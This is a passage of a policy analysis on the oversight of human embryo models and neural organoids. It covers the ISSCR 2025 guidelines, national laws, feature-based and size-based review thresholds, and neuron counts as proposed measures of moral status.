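ISSCR dropped the distinction in August 2025, on the advice of a working group that Clark led with Janet Rossant. The table shows how the group classified some common models.

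| Model | 2021 guidelines | Working group, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Placental or yolk-sac tissue alone | Exempt | Exempt |
| Flat, patterned colonies of cells | Report only | Exempt |
| Gastruloids | Report only | Committee approval |
| Peri-gastruloids | Report only | Committee approval |
| Blastoids and complete post-implantation models | Committee approval | Committee approval |

The new guidelines, as ISSCR (2025) summarises them, require every three-dimensional human embryo model to have a clear scientific rationale, a defined endpoint and appropriate oversight. Clark and colleagues add that the research team should explain why a simpler model would not suffice, and that an open-ended time limit "is never appropriate". A team that wants more time must return to the oversight committee.

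Nobody may transfer an embryo model of any kind to the uterus of a living person or animal, or grow one in an artificial system to the point of potential viability. The second prohibition is new. Clark and colleagues wanted it because some commercial and other groups had raised the possibility of growing models that far. PET reports that when the working group was asked at a webinar what "viability" meant, it said survival outside the artificial structure. That definition leaves the limit uncertain, since neonatal medicine keeps changing what can survive.

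Under this scheme, a model needs approval if it is three-dimensional and organised like an embryo, with no numerical threshold for review. The committee then sets a limit for the project. This should miss fewer models that warrant review than the old split did, but it should also require review of more models that don't. PET notes, for example, that a team using a model only as a convenient way to make a certain cell type would still need approval.

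Committees can still miss some cases because they usually review one protocol at a time, as Lewis and Holm (2026) point out in *Human stem cell-based embryo models and the 2025 ISSCR Guidelines*. A laboratory could develop placental tissue in one exempt project and an artificial womb lining in another, and the committee could learn late that the laboratory planned to combine them with an embryo model. Lewis and Holm suggest a short notification when a team plans such a step. They also find the limits of the exemption unclear, because the guidelines exempt three-dimensional systems that model a specific stage or structure but give no test for when a partial model has become an embryo model.

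### National rules

The ISSCR's guidelines are not law, and they leave open whether a model that resembles an embryo closely enough counts as one. Governments have answered that question differently.

Australia already regulates some embryo models as embryos. Luijkx and colleagues explain that the legal definition covers an entity created by fertilisation or "any other process that initiates organised development", provided it has the potential to reach at least the stage at which the primitive streak appears. Australia's advisers treat an "intact" model as meeting this definition even if it skips stages or never forms a streak. Embryo research law therefore applies to blastoids, but not to models without the full set of supporting tissues. This distinction is close to the one that ISSCR abandoned, and it carries the same risk of missing incomplete models that develop a long way.

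In the UK, embryo models are currently outside the HFEA's licensing system. This reflects a judgement about today's models, since the statute does not permanently exclude them. The 1990 Act defines an embryo as "a live human embryo", which is circular but does not depend on how the embryo was made. *A Turing Test for Embryos*, a commentary by the law firm Bristows, argues that this is an advantage because courts can interpret the word in the light of current science. If a model could develop as an embryo does, it would legally be an embryo without new legislation, and keeping it without a licence would be a crime.

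British researchers have a voluntary code of practice, which PET and Cambridge Reproduction, a university research network, published in 2024. It covers all human embryo models, integrated or not, and recommends oversight in proportion to a model's complexity. It also proposed a national oversight committee and a register of projects, but PET was still seeking money for both at the time of ISSCR's update. A voluntary code can strongly influence researchers in a small field who depend on the same funders and journals, but it has little influence on a private company that needs neither.

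Dutch law defines an embryo as one or more cells with the potential to grow into a person, Luijkx and colleagues report. Nobody can ethically test whether an embryo model has this potential, and no animal model has demonstrated it, so models are outside the law for now. The Health Council of the Netherlands wants the law to cover "intact" models, which it describes as having all the cell types needed to go through the normal embryonic stages. It calls these non-conventional embryos and would apply its proposed 28-day limit to them. Applying the limit would raise the problem of when to start counting the days.

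French advisers took the opposite view. The Conseil d'orientation, which advises France's biomedicine agency, concluded that models "cannot, in essence, be equivalent to embryos", because researchers make them from stem cells and for research. It recommended rules stricter than those for ordinary cell lines and looser than those for embryos. France has since adapted ISSCR's recommendations for national use, according to PET. *Embryo research and stem cells in France* (Willows, 2026) discusses how the next revision of the country's bioethics law could change the position again. Japan took a similar view in its 2026 guidelines. *Balancing flexibility and ethical oversight* (Kamisato and Akutsu, 2026) describes fairly flexible oversight for current models, with a ban on reproductive use.

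The French argument from origin looks weak as a claim about moral status. People conceived by IVF do not count for less because of how they began, and it is hard to see why a stem cell origin should matter if the result were the same. BMJ's *When embryo-likeness has moral consequences* (2026) argues that a model that resembles an embryo in the morally relevant ways has the same moral status, whatever it is called, but accepts that different regulations might still be justified. This is compatible with the Nuffield Council's position that models should be governed separately even if scientists could no longer tell them apart from embryos, partly because separate rules would be easier to tailor.

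Much also depends on what "potential" means. Luijkx and colleagues distinguish three senses: that something could become a person under the right conditions, that it is likely to, or that it has an inner disposition to. An embryo left in a dish has almost no chance of becoming a person, but many people would say it has the disposition. A gastruloid that advances only because a researcher keeps supplying missing signals arguably lacks the disposition, though it might be able to become a person with enough engineering. Two committees using different senses could agree on every laboratory result and still disagree about whether an embryo model has potential.

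### Features instead of days

A rule could be based on what a model has developed or could develop, instead of its age in days. Rivron, Martinez Arias and colleagues (2023), in *An ethical framework for human embryology with embryo models*, looked for "tipping points" at which a model should receive protection similar to an embryo's. They proposed defining an embryo as a group of human cells that has the potential to form a fetus when combined with elements that perform the functions of the supporting tissues and the womb. PET's *New legal definition of embryo proposed* notes that this would exclude every model that existed at the time.

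The proposal has two tests. Bristows compares them to the Turing test, in which an examiner tries to tell a machine from a person. A human model passes the first test if it reaches the normal landmarks of embryo development in a dish. The second test is whether similar models made from the cells of another animal species can grow into live and fertile offspring.

No model has come near passing the second test. Rivron said in GEN's *New definition of embryo, embryo models proposed* in 2023 that no animal model had ever produced a newborn, and Luijkx and colleagues reported the same in January 2026. The test also has a gap. Mice, pigs and monkeys implant and form placentas differently from humans, so neither success nor failure in one of them would show whether a human model could produce a newborn. The rules forbid the direct test, which is to put a human model into a womb, and researchers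 who succeeded at it would have committed a serious crime.

Moris, Martinez Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Morally relevant features warranting ethical oversight in human stem cell-based embryo models*, ask a more practical question, namely what a committee should look at when a proposal arrives. (Rivron is among them.) They name four biological features:

- the stage of development that the model will reach
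- how far it joins several organ systems into one body
- whether it could develop to fetal stages, given both its tissues and the equipment around it
- whether it could form working neural circuits.

Features that worry the public, such as a beating heart, fingers or the beginnings of a face, may have no moral importance in themselves, but a committee should know about them.

In practice, a team would name a developmental window and an endpoint. It might study how somites form, for example, and stop when their cells begin to separate and migrate. The team would also say how often and by what method it will check, and would need a new review to go further. The framework also covers attempts to remove a concern by changing the model's design. A laboratory might grow an advanced model in anaesthetic so that it could not feel anything, but Moris and colleagues observe that this raises a different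 question about a being whose capacities have been deliberately suppressed.

They say explicitly that none of these features is a cut-off. *A two-tier framework for responsible research on human embryo models* (2026) does propose cut-offs, based on the principle that no model should ever become capable of sentience. Ordinary oversight would end when the neural tube closes, or when the model has both a set number of somites and limb buds, which happens at about day 28 in an embryo. Work under stricter oversight could continue to the equivalent of day 56. Somites are a practical marker because they appear one pair after another and an inspector can count them. But partial models are a problem for limits based on features as well as limits based on age. A model with a lot of brain-like tissue that never folded into a tube, and no limbs, would apparently meet neither criterion.

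### Whether a laboratory can check

Some features, such as beating tissue or a closed tube, are easy to see under a microscope. For earlier and subtler events, researchers stain for proteins that mark particular tissues. Oldak and colleagues, for instance, looked at one end of the disc for a protein called T, which marks the future rear of the body, where the primitive streak forms.

Staining of this kind generally kills the structure, so a laboratory has to stain a sample and infer the state of the rest. That is difficult when so few clumps succeed. In the Weizmann experiments, only about 4 in 1,000 clumps (0.42 percent) had the expected organisation on day 8. A laboratory that stained 50 of those 1,000 at random would have about a 19 percent chance of including any of the four. Researchers can improve the odds by first picking out promising clumps under the microscope. They can also watch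 a living model by using cells with added genes that make chosen tissues glow. Oldak and colleagues tried one such cell line, and 0.08 percent of its clumps formed properly.

A model can also look like an embryo but contain different cells. NexoScience's *Human blastoid models* (2026) reports that Hani Jieun Kim, Pengyi Yang and their colleagues in Sydney compared four kinds of blastoid with a map of more than 14,000 cells from real embryos. None matched fully. Two contained all three of the main cell types, while the others had large shares of cells unlike any in an embryo, and one lacked a whole cell type. Such a comparison is probably the best check available for early models. There is little reference material for later ones, because researchers have cultured embryos only to about day 14 and tissue from terminations is rare. The embryo rule therefore limits the evidence for judging the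 models that people hoped would replace embryos.

A model's potential to become a fetus is much harder to check than its structure. Luijkx and colleagues found no agreement on which measurements predict this potential or how much weight each should have. Prediction is poor even for real embryos. Among patients under 35, 54.5 percent of single-embryo transfers led to a live birth, so almost half of the embryos that specialists had judged good enough did not develop to term, for reasons that could lie in the embryo or the womb. Regulators can therefore enforce a rule based on whether a neural tube has closed, at least with careful sampling, but a rule based on whether a model could become a fetus will rely on expert opinion for some time.

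One objection to this approach is that it is vaguer than a numerical limit, so two committees might read "proportionate to the complexity of the model" quite differently. Moris and colleagues make the same criticism of the existing guidelines, but their own multi-factor assessment only partly answers it. Lewis and Holm see a more basic problem. They argue that ISSCR has never explained why culture should be time-limited or why particular milestones matter, which leaves committees without a principle for deciding hard cases.

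The objection is strong against open-ended judgements about potential but weaker against milestones, because a day count is less precise here than it seems. Day 8 in one recipe can correspond to day 14 in an embryo. The committee should probably choose the milestone first and then convert it into a number of days for each recipe, using the fastest structures in pilot batches and leaving a margin for the two-day spread. An inspector could still check a logbook, but the committee would have to redo the conversion whenever the laboratory changed its recipe.

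## Neural organoids and the proposals for a size or complexity threshold

A committee reviewing an embryo model can pick a milestone from normal development, such as the closing of the neural tube, and tell the laboratory to stop there. Neural organoids have no agreed milestone, because nobody knows what human brain tissue would need before it could feel anything. Size is the obvious substitute, because a laboratory can measure an organoid's width or estimate its number of neurons, and it seems reasonable to worry more about a large network of neurons than about a tiny one.

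The worry is about the organoid's own moral status and, in some experiments, about the animal that carries it. Organoid research could also endanger people. The Asilomar Conference's *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research* (2026) mentions weapons aimed at the human nervous system, for example, but an organoid's size would be a poor guide to that risk.

### What laboratories can grow

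To make a neural organoid, researchers place human stem cells in a dish that the cells cannot stick to, let them clump together, and supply nutrients and chemical signals. The clump then forms brain-like structures largely by itself. Some methods steer the cells towards one brain region, such as the cortex (the brain's outer layer), and others let several regions develop at once.

The largest neural organoids contain one or two million neurons and are about the size of a peppercorn, according to The Scientist. That is comparable to a bee's brain. A human brain has nearly 90 billion neurons, more than 40,000 times as many.

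The Asilomar Conference report describes organoids that survived in culture for nearly two years, while the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Neural organoids*, published in May 2026, gives the record as five years. Most organoids resemble the brain of a fetus a few months after conception, although some of the oldest have developed a few features of a newborn's brain.

Neurons in an organoid fire spontaneously, sometimes in coordinated patterns. At least one team has reported oscillations, the rhythmic waves of activity found in brains from flies to humans. Organoids joined to retinal tissue have responded to light. These results show that the cells form circuits, but they are weak evidence of feeling, since a circuit can respond to light without experiencing it.

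### Why organoids stay small

An organoid has no blood supply, so oxygen has to diffuse in from the surrounding liquid. Cells near the surface use some of it, and beyond a certain depth none is left and the cells die. Nutrients run out in the same way, and waste from the centre has to travel the same distance to get out.

For a ball of tissue that uses oxygen evenly, a standard formula gives the largest radius at which oxygen still reaches the centre:

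R = √(6DC / q)

In this formula, C is the oxygen concentration at the surface, D is a measure of how quickly oxygen spreads through the tissue, and q is the rate at which the tissue uses it. Rough values for adult brain tissue give a radius of about 0.3 millimetres. Tissue that uses less oxygen can be thicker. The radius is proportional to the square root of C, so doubling the oxygen concentration in the liquid increases the radius by only about 41 percent.

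Organoids can reach a few millimetres across because the outside can keep growing while the core dies. In an organoid 4 millimetres wide with only its outer 0.3 millimetres alive, about 61 percent of the volume would be dead. Diameter is therefore a poor measure of how many working neurons an organoid contains, since two organoids of the same width could have very different numbers depending on how much of each is dead.

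### Three ways past the limit

The most direct solution is to add blood vessels. Vessels carry oxygen into the interior, so a cell's survival depends on its distance from the nearest vessel rather than from the surface, and the tissue could in principle grow much larger. Vessels also need fluid flowing through them, and some laboratories combine organoids with "organ-on-chip" devices, which move fluid through tiny channels. Neither method has removed the size limit so far. The Nuffield Council describes a 2025 organoid that combined several brain regions with vessel-forming cells but still lacked a complete network of vessels.

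Assembloids avoid the problem because each organoid stays small enough to survive on the oxygen and nutrients that soak in. The laboratory places two or more organoids side by side until nerve fibres grow between them. Most assembloids join two to four types of organoid. One from 2025 joined four to model the route that touch and pain signals take from the body through the spinal cord and thalamus (a relay station deep in the brain) to the cortex. In another, stimulating the cortical part made a piece of muscle twitch.

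A size threshold applied to each organoid would miss large circuits made by joining smaller organoids. If a rule required review of any organoid with more than 3 million neurons, a laboratory could join four organoids of 2 million each without triggering review, even though the resulting circuit would have 8 million neurons.

In Stanford Law School's *As Brain Organoid Science Grows More Complex, So Do the Questions*, Henry Greely, who also proposed the need-based limit on embryo culture, suggests that an assembloid of 20 connected organoids could be about the size of a mouse brain. He adds, "We're pretty damn sure that mice feel pain." At 2 million neurons each, the organoids would have 40 million in total, compared with about 70 million in a mouse brain. Greely's estimate is in the right range, though nobody has built such an assembloid.

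A regulator could count the neurons in the whole assembloid, but it would then have to decide whether several organoids become one when they touch, when fibres cross between them, or when a signal passes. Electronics make this harder because they could link organoids that never touch. In one experiment, a robot scanned Braille letters and a computer delivered each one to organoids as a pattern of electrical pulses. Software reading the organoids' activity identified the letter 61 percent of the time from a single organoid and 83 percent when researchers combined data from more of them. The experiment only pooled the organoids' outputs, but a future system could pass signals from one organoid to another, forming a circuit.

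A limit on diameter would also miss flat cultures. Ishida, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *Ethics and Regulation of Human Brain Organoid Research*, point out that a single layer of neurons can show electrical activity as complex as an organoid's if researchers treat it appropriately. They see flat cultures and organoids as points on a spectrum. The best-known claim that neurons in a dish had learned to pursue a goal came from a 2022 experiment that connected a flat culture to a simulated game.

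The third way past the limit is to transplant an organoid into an animal's brain. The animal's blood vessels supply the organoid with oxygen, and the animal's nerves can provide the signals from the outside world that tissue in a dish lacks. The quantity the regulator has to measure then changes to the share of the animal's brain that is human.

### Whether any law sets a number

The Nuffield Council reviewed the rules in the UK, Germany, the United States and China, and reported neither a numerical limit on the size of a neural organoid nor a number that triggers review in any of them. The evidence for Japan is less direct.

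| Country | What governs neural organoids in a dish | Number for size or complexity |
|---|---|---|
| UK | Rules on the donated cells, but none on the organoid itself | None |
| Germany | Rules on embryos and embryonic stem cell lines | None |
| United States | Funders' rules and institutional committees | None |
| China | National ethical guidelines from April 2025 | None published |
| Japan | Apparently no organoid-specific framework before April 2025 | None known |

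British law has a gap for neural organoids because the Human Tissue Act excludes material created outside the body, and the HFEA's authority ends once researchers have turned an embryo into a cell line. German law sets a cut-off by date, allowing researchers to import and use only embryonic stem cell lines created before 1 May 2007, but this restriction does not apply to organoids made from reprogrammed adult cells. In the United States, such organoids are largely unregulated at federal level. The European Union funded HYBRIDA, a research project on organoid ethics, but has no statute on organoid size.

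China has gone furthest. Wang and Liu (2025) report in *Ethical Guideline for Organoid Research* that China's guidelines set stricter standards for brain organoids than for most other organoids. The guidelines require monitoring for signs of consciousness by several methods, including recordings of electrical activity. *What counts as an embryo?* notes that they are regarded as binding despite their name.

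Accounts differ on whether the Chinese guidelines also limit complexity. Ishida and colleagues write that the guidelines implement "complexity caps", while the Nuffield Council reports that they have no quantitative thresholds yet. Both rely on the same English commentary, *Charting bioethical frontiers* (Zhou, Lei and Han, 2025). The most likely explanation is that the guidelines call for limits on complexity without giving a figure, in which case a laboratory could not tell when it had reached the limit.

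The main evidence about Japan comes from Ishida and colleagues, several of whom work there. They describe China's guidelines as the first national framework specifically for brain organoids, which implies that Japan had none at the time. Japan may have adopted a rule since, or its more general guidance may include a relevant provision.

The ISSCR's international guidelines set no numerical threshold either. Under them, researchers need only report work on neural organoids in a dish, however complex the tissue, but need a committee's approval for every three-dimensional embryo model. A 2026 review, *Ethical review key considerations for organoid applications in biomedical research*, lists thresholds for consciousness and quantitative standards for mixing species among the remaining gaps in ethical review.

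### What the proposals would measure

Most published proposals look for signs that an organoid might be sentient, and treat size as at most one clue.

In 2019 the bioethicists Julian Koplin and Julian Savulescu proposed giving organoids extra protection once they reached the stage of development at which a fetus might be conscious, which cautious estimates put at about 20 weeks. The proposal is attractive because a committee could apply it by treating similar brain tissue similarly, without needing a theory of consciousness.

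A laboratory could compare an organoid with a fetal brain today, but the result would depend on which features it compared. An organoid kept alive for several years may share some molecular features with a newborn's brain, which would place it well past 20 weeks. Its anatomy would suggest a much earlier stage, since present methods produce nothing more mature than parts of an early prenatal brain, according to Ishida and colleagues. Embryo models raise the same difficulty, because one part can develop without the others. Anyone using fetal age as a threshold would first have to decide which features count, and those features would need to be connected with feeling.

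Andrea Lavazza and Marcello Massimini suggested in 2018 that researchers could adapt for organoids a test used on patients with brain injuries, the perturbational complexity index. A doctor delivers a magnetic pulse to the patient's brain and records how the activity spreads. A computer turns the recording into a grid of ones and zeros showing which areas responded and when, and then compresses the grid. If only one area responds, or every area does the same thing, the grid compresses easily and the score is low. A widespread and varied response is hard to compress and scores high.

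The scale runs from 0 to 1. In 2016 Silvia Casarotto and colleagues tested people whose state was known and found that a cut-off of 0.31 separated those who were conscious from those who were not. Researchers could run a version of this test on an organoid now, because they already stimulate organoids and record from them with electrodes. But the cut-off would mean little, because researchers set it using whole human brains and checked it against people who could later say whether they had experienced anything. An organoid can't report this, so a score of 0.4 might reflect consciousness or only the placement of the electrodes.

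The philosophers Jonathan Birch and Heather Browning argued in 2021 for a precautionary approach that would bring some organoids under the laws protecting research animals. The model is Britain's treatment of crabs, lobsters and octopuses. A review led by Birch assessed those animals against eight neural and behavioural criteria, and Parliament extended legal recognition to them without waiting for proof of sentience. An organoid in a dish has almost no behaviour to assess, so a committee would have to rely mainly on the criteria about neural structure.

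Birch's 2024 book *The Edge of Sentience* offers a more specific marker. An organoid with a working brainstem that regulated arousal and produced sleep-wake cycles would be a "sentience candidate", meaning it has a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore. A laboratory could look for both with existing methods. This is probably the most usable of the proposed markers, but it depends on the view that the brainstem matters more than the cortex. Someone who thinks consciousness arises in the cortex would worry about organoids that this test misses.

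Ishida and colleagues set out the recommendations of the Asia Pacific Neuroethics Working Group, which adopt the idea of a sentience candidate but propose no measurable trigger. The group also proposes a principle of proportionality, under which an experiment needs stronger justification the closer it might bring an organoid to sentience. Researchers would have to show that the aim was important, that an organoid was a suitable means, and that less troubling methods would not work. Organoids with no plausible sign of sentience would need no extra protection.

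A committee could start asking those questions now, since animal research committees already ask similar ones. But someone must first recognise which projects involve a sentience candidate, and the group does not list signs to look for. Its approach would therefore help committees review projects more than it would help decide which projects need review.

### The Asilomar meeting

Nearly 70 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 10 to 12 November 2025, according to Stanford Medicine's *Considering assembloids and organoids*. Greely and the neuroscientist Sergiu Pașca, a pioneer of assembloids, organised the meeting, and the report followed in September 2026. They chose Asilomar because scientists had met there in 1975 to agree on safety rules for recombinant DNA.

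This time the Asilomar participants set no rules. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, reported general agreement that organoids and assembloids are still too simple to require immediate action. According to the conference report, this is because organoids lack the connections between thalamus and cortex that many scientists think are essential for consciousness in mammals. Organoids in a dish also have no sense organs, no means of acting and no body to regulate.

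Some of those reasons may weaken before others. The four-part assembloid already connects a model thalamus to a model cortex, although a simple chain of tissue is far from the dense two-way circuits of a living brain. Biocomputing systems, which link neurons to computers, provide inputs and outputs of a sort. A list of missing features is therefore a reasonable guide to what committees should watch for, and each can appear without an increase in size.

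Participants suggested comparing organoids with simple animals, tracking signs such as sustained oscillations, and developing better theories of how neural organisation relates to feeling. They also proposed "review triggers", which this report would call review thresholds, specifying which combinations of "size, complexity, and/or function" require ethical review instead of a simple report. The proposal gives no numbers, and the "and/or" leaves open whether size alone could trigger a review.

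If any one of the three measures were enough to trigger review, a large but inactive organoid would need review, and so would a small one with unusual activity. This rule would produce more false alarms than requiring a project to cross all three thresholds, which would lead to fewer reviews but miss more cases, including the small organoid. The first rule seems better when a review takes a committee an afternoon.

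The report leaves the thresholds to academic work that would run alongside an initial two- or three-year effort to write guidelines. The guidelines could be issued before that work is finished. One working group at the meeting observed that there is no central record of organoid research, so a regulator could not now estimate how many projects a given threshold would cover.

### The Nuffield Council's report and what followed

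The Nuffield Council concluded that neural organoids currently lack the biological complexity that might indicate a capacity for sentience. It described them as models of the brain and its parts, not actual brains, and judged new primary legislation premature. It recommended keeping that judgement under review.

For now it asked for national guidance identifying features that warrant closer scrutiny. The presence of such a feature would trigger a more thorough ethical review and would not imply that the research was wrong or had to stop. The Council suggested starting with three kinds of feature:

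- the organoid itself, such as complexity comparable to that of a human or a protected animal
- the experimental arrangement, such as a link to a computer or a transplant into an animal embryo
- the purpose, such as enhancing cognition or reproducing a response to pain.

An experiment's purpose may be the easiest of these to check, since a research team has to state it before starting. If a laboratory sets out to reproduce a pain response, a committee can ask why and how closely, whatever the size of the tissue. Purpose is a weaker guide to what will develop, because a team could build something with troubling properties while studying something else.

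The Nuffield Council also wants every institution to log its neural organoid projects, and wants biobanks, funders and regulators to discuss collecting the data nationally. Companies would be harder to cover. The Swiss firm FinalSpark lets researchers stimulate living neural cultures over the internet for about $1,000 a month, and does not require them to say what they intend to do. A university ethics committee might never hear of an experiment run this way.

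The Health Research Authority (HRA, 2026), which oversees health research in the UK, welcomed the call for guidance but noted that organoid work comes within its remit only if it involves people or their tissue. In July, participants at a meeting convened by the Nuffield Council agreed to form an alliance, coordinated by the Council, to write the guidance. The British Neuroscience Association says in *BNA helps shape national best practice for neural organoid research* (2026) that the guidance should cover sentience and ways of monitoring research. The association has offered its expertise and agrees that no new primary legislation is needed at present. The alliance had not yet written the guidance at that point, so British committees had no agreed list of features to use.

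### Human tissue in animal brains

Transplanting an organoid into an animal raises a different question, because the animal can already suffer. Insoo Hyun, a bioethicist who helped write the ISSCR's guidelines, told NPR that his immediate concern was protecting these animals (Hamilton, 2025). The human tissue might cause them pain or distress, or change what they can feel.

The most obvious measure is the share of the host's brain that is human. In 2022 Omer Revah, Felicity Gore and colleagues at Stanford transplanted human cortical organoids into newborn rats. The grafts grew about ninefold in volume over three months and eventually filled roughly a third of one hemisphere. Some of the human neurons responded when the researchers moved the rats' whiskers. The team also made human neurons sensitive to light, and stimulating those neurons could prompt trained rats to seek a reward.

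A graft that fills a third of one hemisphere of a rat's brain takes up about 17 percent of the volume of both hemispheres. A rat has roughly 200 million neurons, most of them in the cerebellum, so if the graft contained 3 million human neurons, they would make up about 1.5 percent of the total. A 10 percent limit would therefore stop the experiment if it applied to the volume of the hemispheres, but allow it if it applied to the number of neurons.

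Neither figure shows how much the tissue affects the animal. The Nuffield Council reports that human tissue integrates more fully in newborn rats than in adults, so the same share could have different effects at different ages. It also cites other factors that scientists and ethicists listed in 2005 for transplants into primates, including the host's species, its brain size and the site of the graft. A small graft in a monkey might therefore deserve more scrutiny than a large one in a rat. Nearly all organoid transplants so far have used rodents, but at least one study used monkeys.

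China's guidelines call for limits on mixing human and animal cells in these experiments, but again give no percentage. British guidance sorts experiments into three categories by risk and justification. The middle category, which requires review by a specialist body, includes work that might make an animal's brain function in a more "human-like" way, a term the guidance does not define. The guidance dates from 2011, before the first neural organoids, and the Nuffield Council wants the Home Office to update it.

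The lack of a numerical threshold matters less for transplanted organoids than for organoids in a dish, because animal research committees already review transplants. The Asilomar Conference report points out that these committees normally judge suffering by what is known of the species. That baseline may be wrong for animals with transplants, because a transplant could change their capacities. Monitoring the animals' behaviour during the experiment would probably reveal more than setting a percentage beforehand.

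### The case against early triggers

Limits on organoids would hinder research that is already useful. Researchers used assembloids, which are organoids joined together, to study Timothy syndrome, a rare genetic disorder that affects the heart and brain. They saw neurons fail to migrate normally, which they could not have watched in a human fetus. They then found a drug that restored normal migration in the assembloids, and the drug is now in animal safety tests ahead of clinical trials. A rule against joining organoids might have prevented this discovery, and there is no evidence that it would have spared anything from suffering.

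Ishida and colleagues add that a ban could increase suffering by sending researchers back to animal experiments. The law permits research on mice, which feel pain, if there is good reason for it, so it would be inconsistent to forbid research on an organoid because of a remote chance that it feels something. Brett Kagan, one of the paper's joint first authors, works for Cortical Labs, a company that sells computers containing living neurons, but his employment there does not affect whether the argument is sound.

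The argument depends on organoids replacing animals, which the Nuffield Council says is disputed. Organoid transplants still use animals, and so does Matrigel, a gel in which many laboratories grow organoids, because manufacturers make it from mouse tumours. One mouse yields enough Matrigel for 64 to 192 organoids, so a laboratory growing 1,000 would use about 5 to 16 mice, which is a small number if each organoid replaces an animal.

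The other main objection is that researchers disagree about what the trigger should detect. Integrated information theory links consciousness to how strongly a system's parts affect one another as an integrated whole, so a small, densely connected organoid might qualify. Global workspace theory links it to the wide sharing of information among specialised systems, which organoids mostly lack. A committee might therefore review many organoids if it accepted the first theory and almost none if it accepted the second. A numerical threshold would not settle the disagreement, and it might lead people to think that organoids above it can suffer.

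These are strong reasons not to impose a hard limit now, but weaker reasons to reject a review threshold, because a committee does not need to know that an organoid is sentient before asking its makers a few questions. The workload would depend on how many projects needed review and how long each took, and proper records would help to estimate both.

The first triggers should probably be changes in design: connecting a model thalamus to a model cortex, adding a working blood supply, linking the tissue to sensors, or trying to reproduce pain. A committee can identify all of these in a research plan before work begins. The total number of connected neurons could be a backstop for very large assembloids, provided the rule counted the whole circuit. These triggers would still miss a capacity that emerged unexpectedly, so laboratories would also need to report unusual activity.

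## Neuron counts and model size as measures of moral status

A count of connected neurons might be a useful backstop for very large assembloids. Some economists and philosophers also propose neuron counts as a rough measure of how much each animal's welfare matters. If the measure worked for animals, regulators would have a reason to count neurons in organoids, and perhaps parameters in AI models.

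### The case for counting neurons

Anyone who weighs a policy's effects on people against its effects on animals needs a common scale. Budolfson and Spears, in *Quantifying Animal Well-Being and Overcoming the Challenge of Interspecies Comparisons*, suggest building one from the number of neurons in an animal's brain. They compare this to the way economists use consumption as a stand-in for human welfare, although the two do not match exactly. Their estimate of an animal's capacity for well-being, relative to a human's, is:

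capacity = (n ÷ 86 billion)^ψ

Here n is the animal's number of neurons, 86 billion is the usual figure for a human, and ψ (psi) sets how steeply capacity rises with n. Doubling the number of neurons doubles capacity if ψ is 1 and quadruples it if ψ is 2. The table applies the formula to rough average neuron counts for whole groups of animals.

| Group | Neurons | Years of life equal to one human year, ψ = 1 | Years of life equal to one human year, ψ = 2 |
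|---|---|---|---|
| Mammals | 250 million | 344 | 118,000 |
| Birds | 150 million | 573 | 329,000 |
| Fish | 8 million | 10,750 | 116 million |
| Insects | 100,000 | 860,000 | 740 billion |

Changing ψ from 1 to 2 reduces the weight given to a year of a fish's life by a factor of more than 10,000. Counting neurons more carefully would not show which value is right, so Budolfson and Spears recommend trying several values and seeing whether the decision changes. They call the neuron count an overly simple illustration that might still suit global analyses, and they would use finer measures to compare particular species.

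In *What Neuron Counts Can and Can't Tell Us about Moral Weight*, a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Shriver acknowledges some advantages of using neuron counts to estimate moral weight. Scientists can measure them, and the resulting ranking roughly fits common intuitions, placing humans above chimpanzees, followed by dogs, chickens and fruit flies. Using neuron counts is also probably better than giving animals' own welfare no weight at all, as economists usually do.

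Shriver's worked example compares raising the welfare of 10 people by two points each with doing the same for 5,000 chickens. A human has about 390 times as many neurons as a chicken, so the chickens' 10,000 points shrink to about 25.6, against 20 for the people. (Shriver gives the chickens' total as 12.82 and concludes that the people should come first, but the figures in the example favour the chickens.)

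### Three claims about size

People who say that bigger brains matter more could mean that size shows whether a being is sentient, how much it can feel, or how much its interests count. Evidence for one of these claims is not automatically evidence for the others.

Budolfson and Spears mainly make a claim about how much an animal can feel. Their formula gives every animal with neurons some capacity for well-being, so it cannot identify which animals have none. They mention that a minimum level of cognitive ability might be necessary, but the formula does not include one.

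Inferring how much an animal matters morally from how intensely it feels requires a further argument. If a mouse's worst possible pain is a tenth as intense as a human's, a utilitarian would give the mouse's worst pain less weight because it is less intense. But if a mouse and a human both have a mild pain of the same intensity, the philosopher Peter Singer would count the two equally. Someone who would still favour the human needs a reason other than the amount of pain, and a neuron count does not provide one.

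A small brain might not mean weaker feelings. Shriver describes an argument that feelings track how good or bad a situation is for an animal's survival and reproduction, compared with its other options. On this view, a beetle about to be eaten might feel distress as intense as a person's would be, because each is in the worst situation it could face. Both this argument and the assumption that intensity rises with the number of neurons are speculative.

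A committee first has to decide which entities to examine, so a review threshold depends mostly on the claim about whether a being is sentient. Neuron counts give that claim the least support.

### What happens when the counts are tested

Most of the neurons in a human brain are in the cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement. *When is a brain organoid a sentience candidate?* (Birch, 2024) gives figures of 69 billion neurons in the cerebellum and 16 billion in the cortex. Someone looking for the seat of consciousness by neuron count alone would choose the cerebellum and, Birch writes, "be completely wrong".

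The best evidence that consciousness doesn't require a cerebellum comes from people born without one. Live Science's *Extraordinary Brain* describes a 24-year-old woman in China whose doctors found only fluid where her cerebellum should have been. She had not walked until she was four and had never walked steadily, but she was plainly conscious, since she could tell her doctors that she had been dizzy all her life. Other people with the condition have had varying difficulties with movement, speech and learning, so the cerebellum is clearly important. *Small but Mighty* argues that it contributes to thought as well as movement, partly because its outer parts expanded in evolution along with the cortex's association regions.

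She would have roughly 17 billion neurons if the rest of her brain were typical. Under the formula, her capacity for well-being would be about a fifth of another person's if ψ is 1 and about 4 percent if ψ is 2, and hardly anyone would accept either figure.

Elephants cause the opposite problem. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reported 257 billion neurons in the brain of one African elephant, three times the human figure. The formula would put an elephant's capacity at three times a human's, or nine times if ψ is 2. But 97.5 percent of those neurons were in the cerebellum, where they may help control the trunk or process very low-pitched calls. The cortex had only 5.6 billion, about a third as many as the human cortex.

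Counting only cortical neurons would rank humans above elephants again, but it would also exclude insects, which have no cortex, unless researchers chose another part of the insect brain to count. *The uniqueness of the human brain* reports that cortical neuron counts can differ by a factor of two or more among healthy people, and nobody thinks their moral status differs accordingly.

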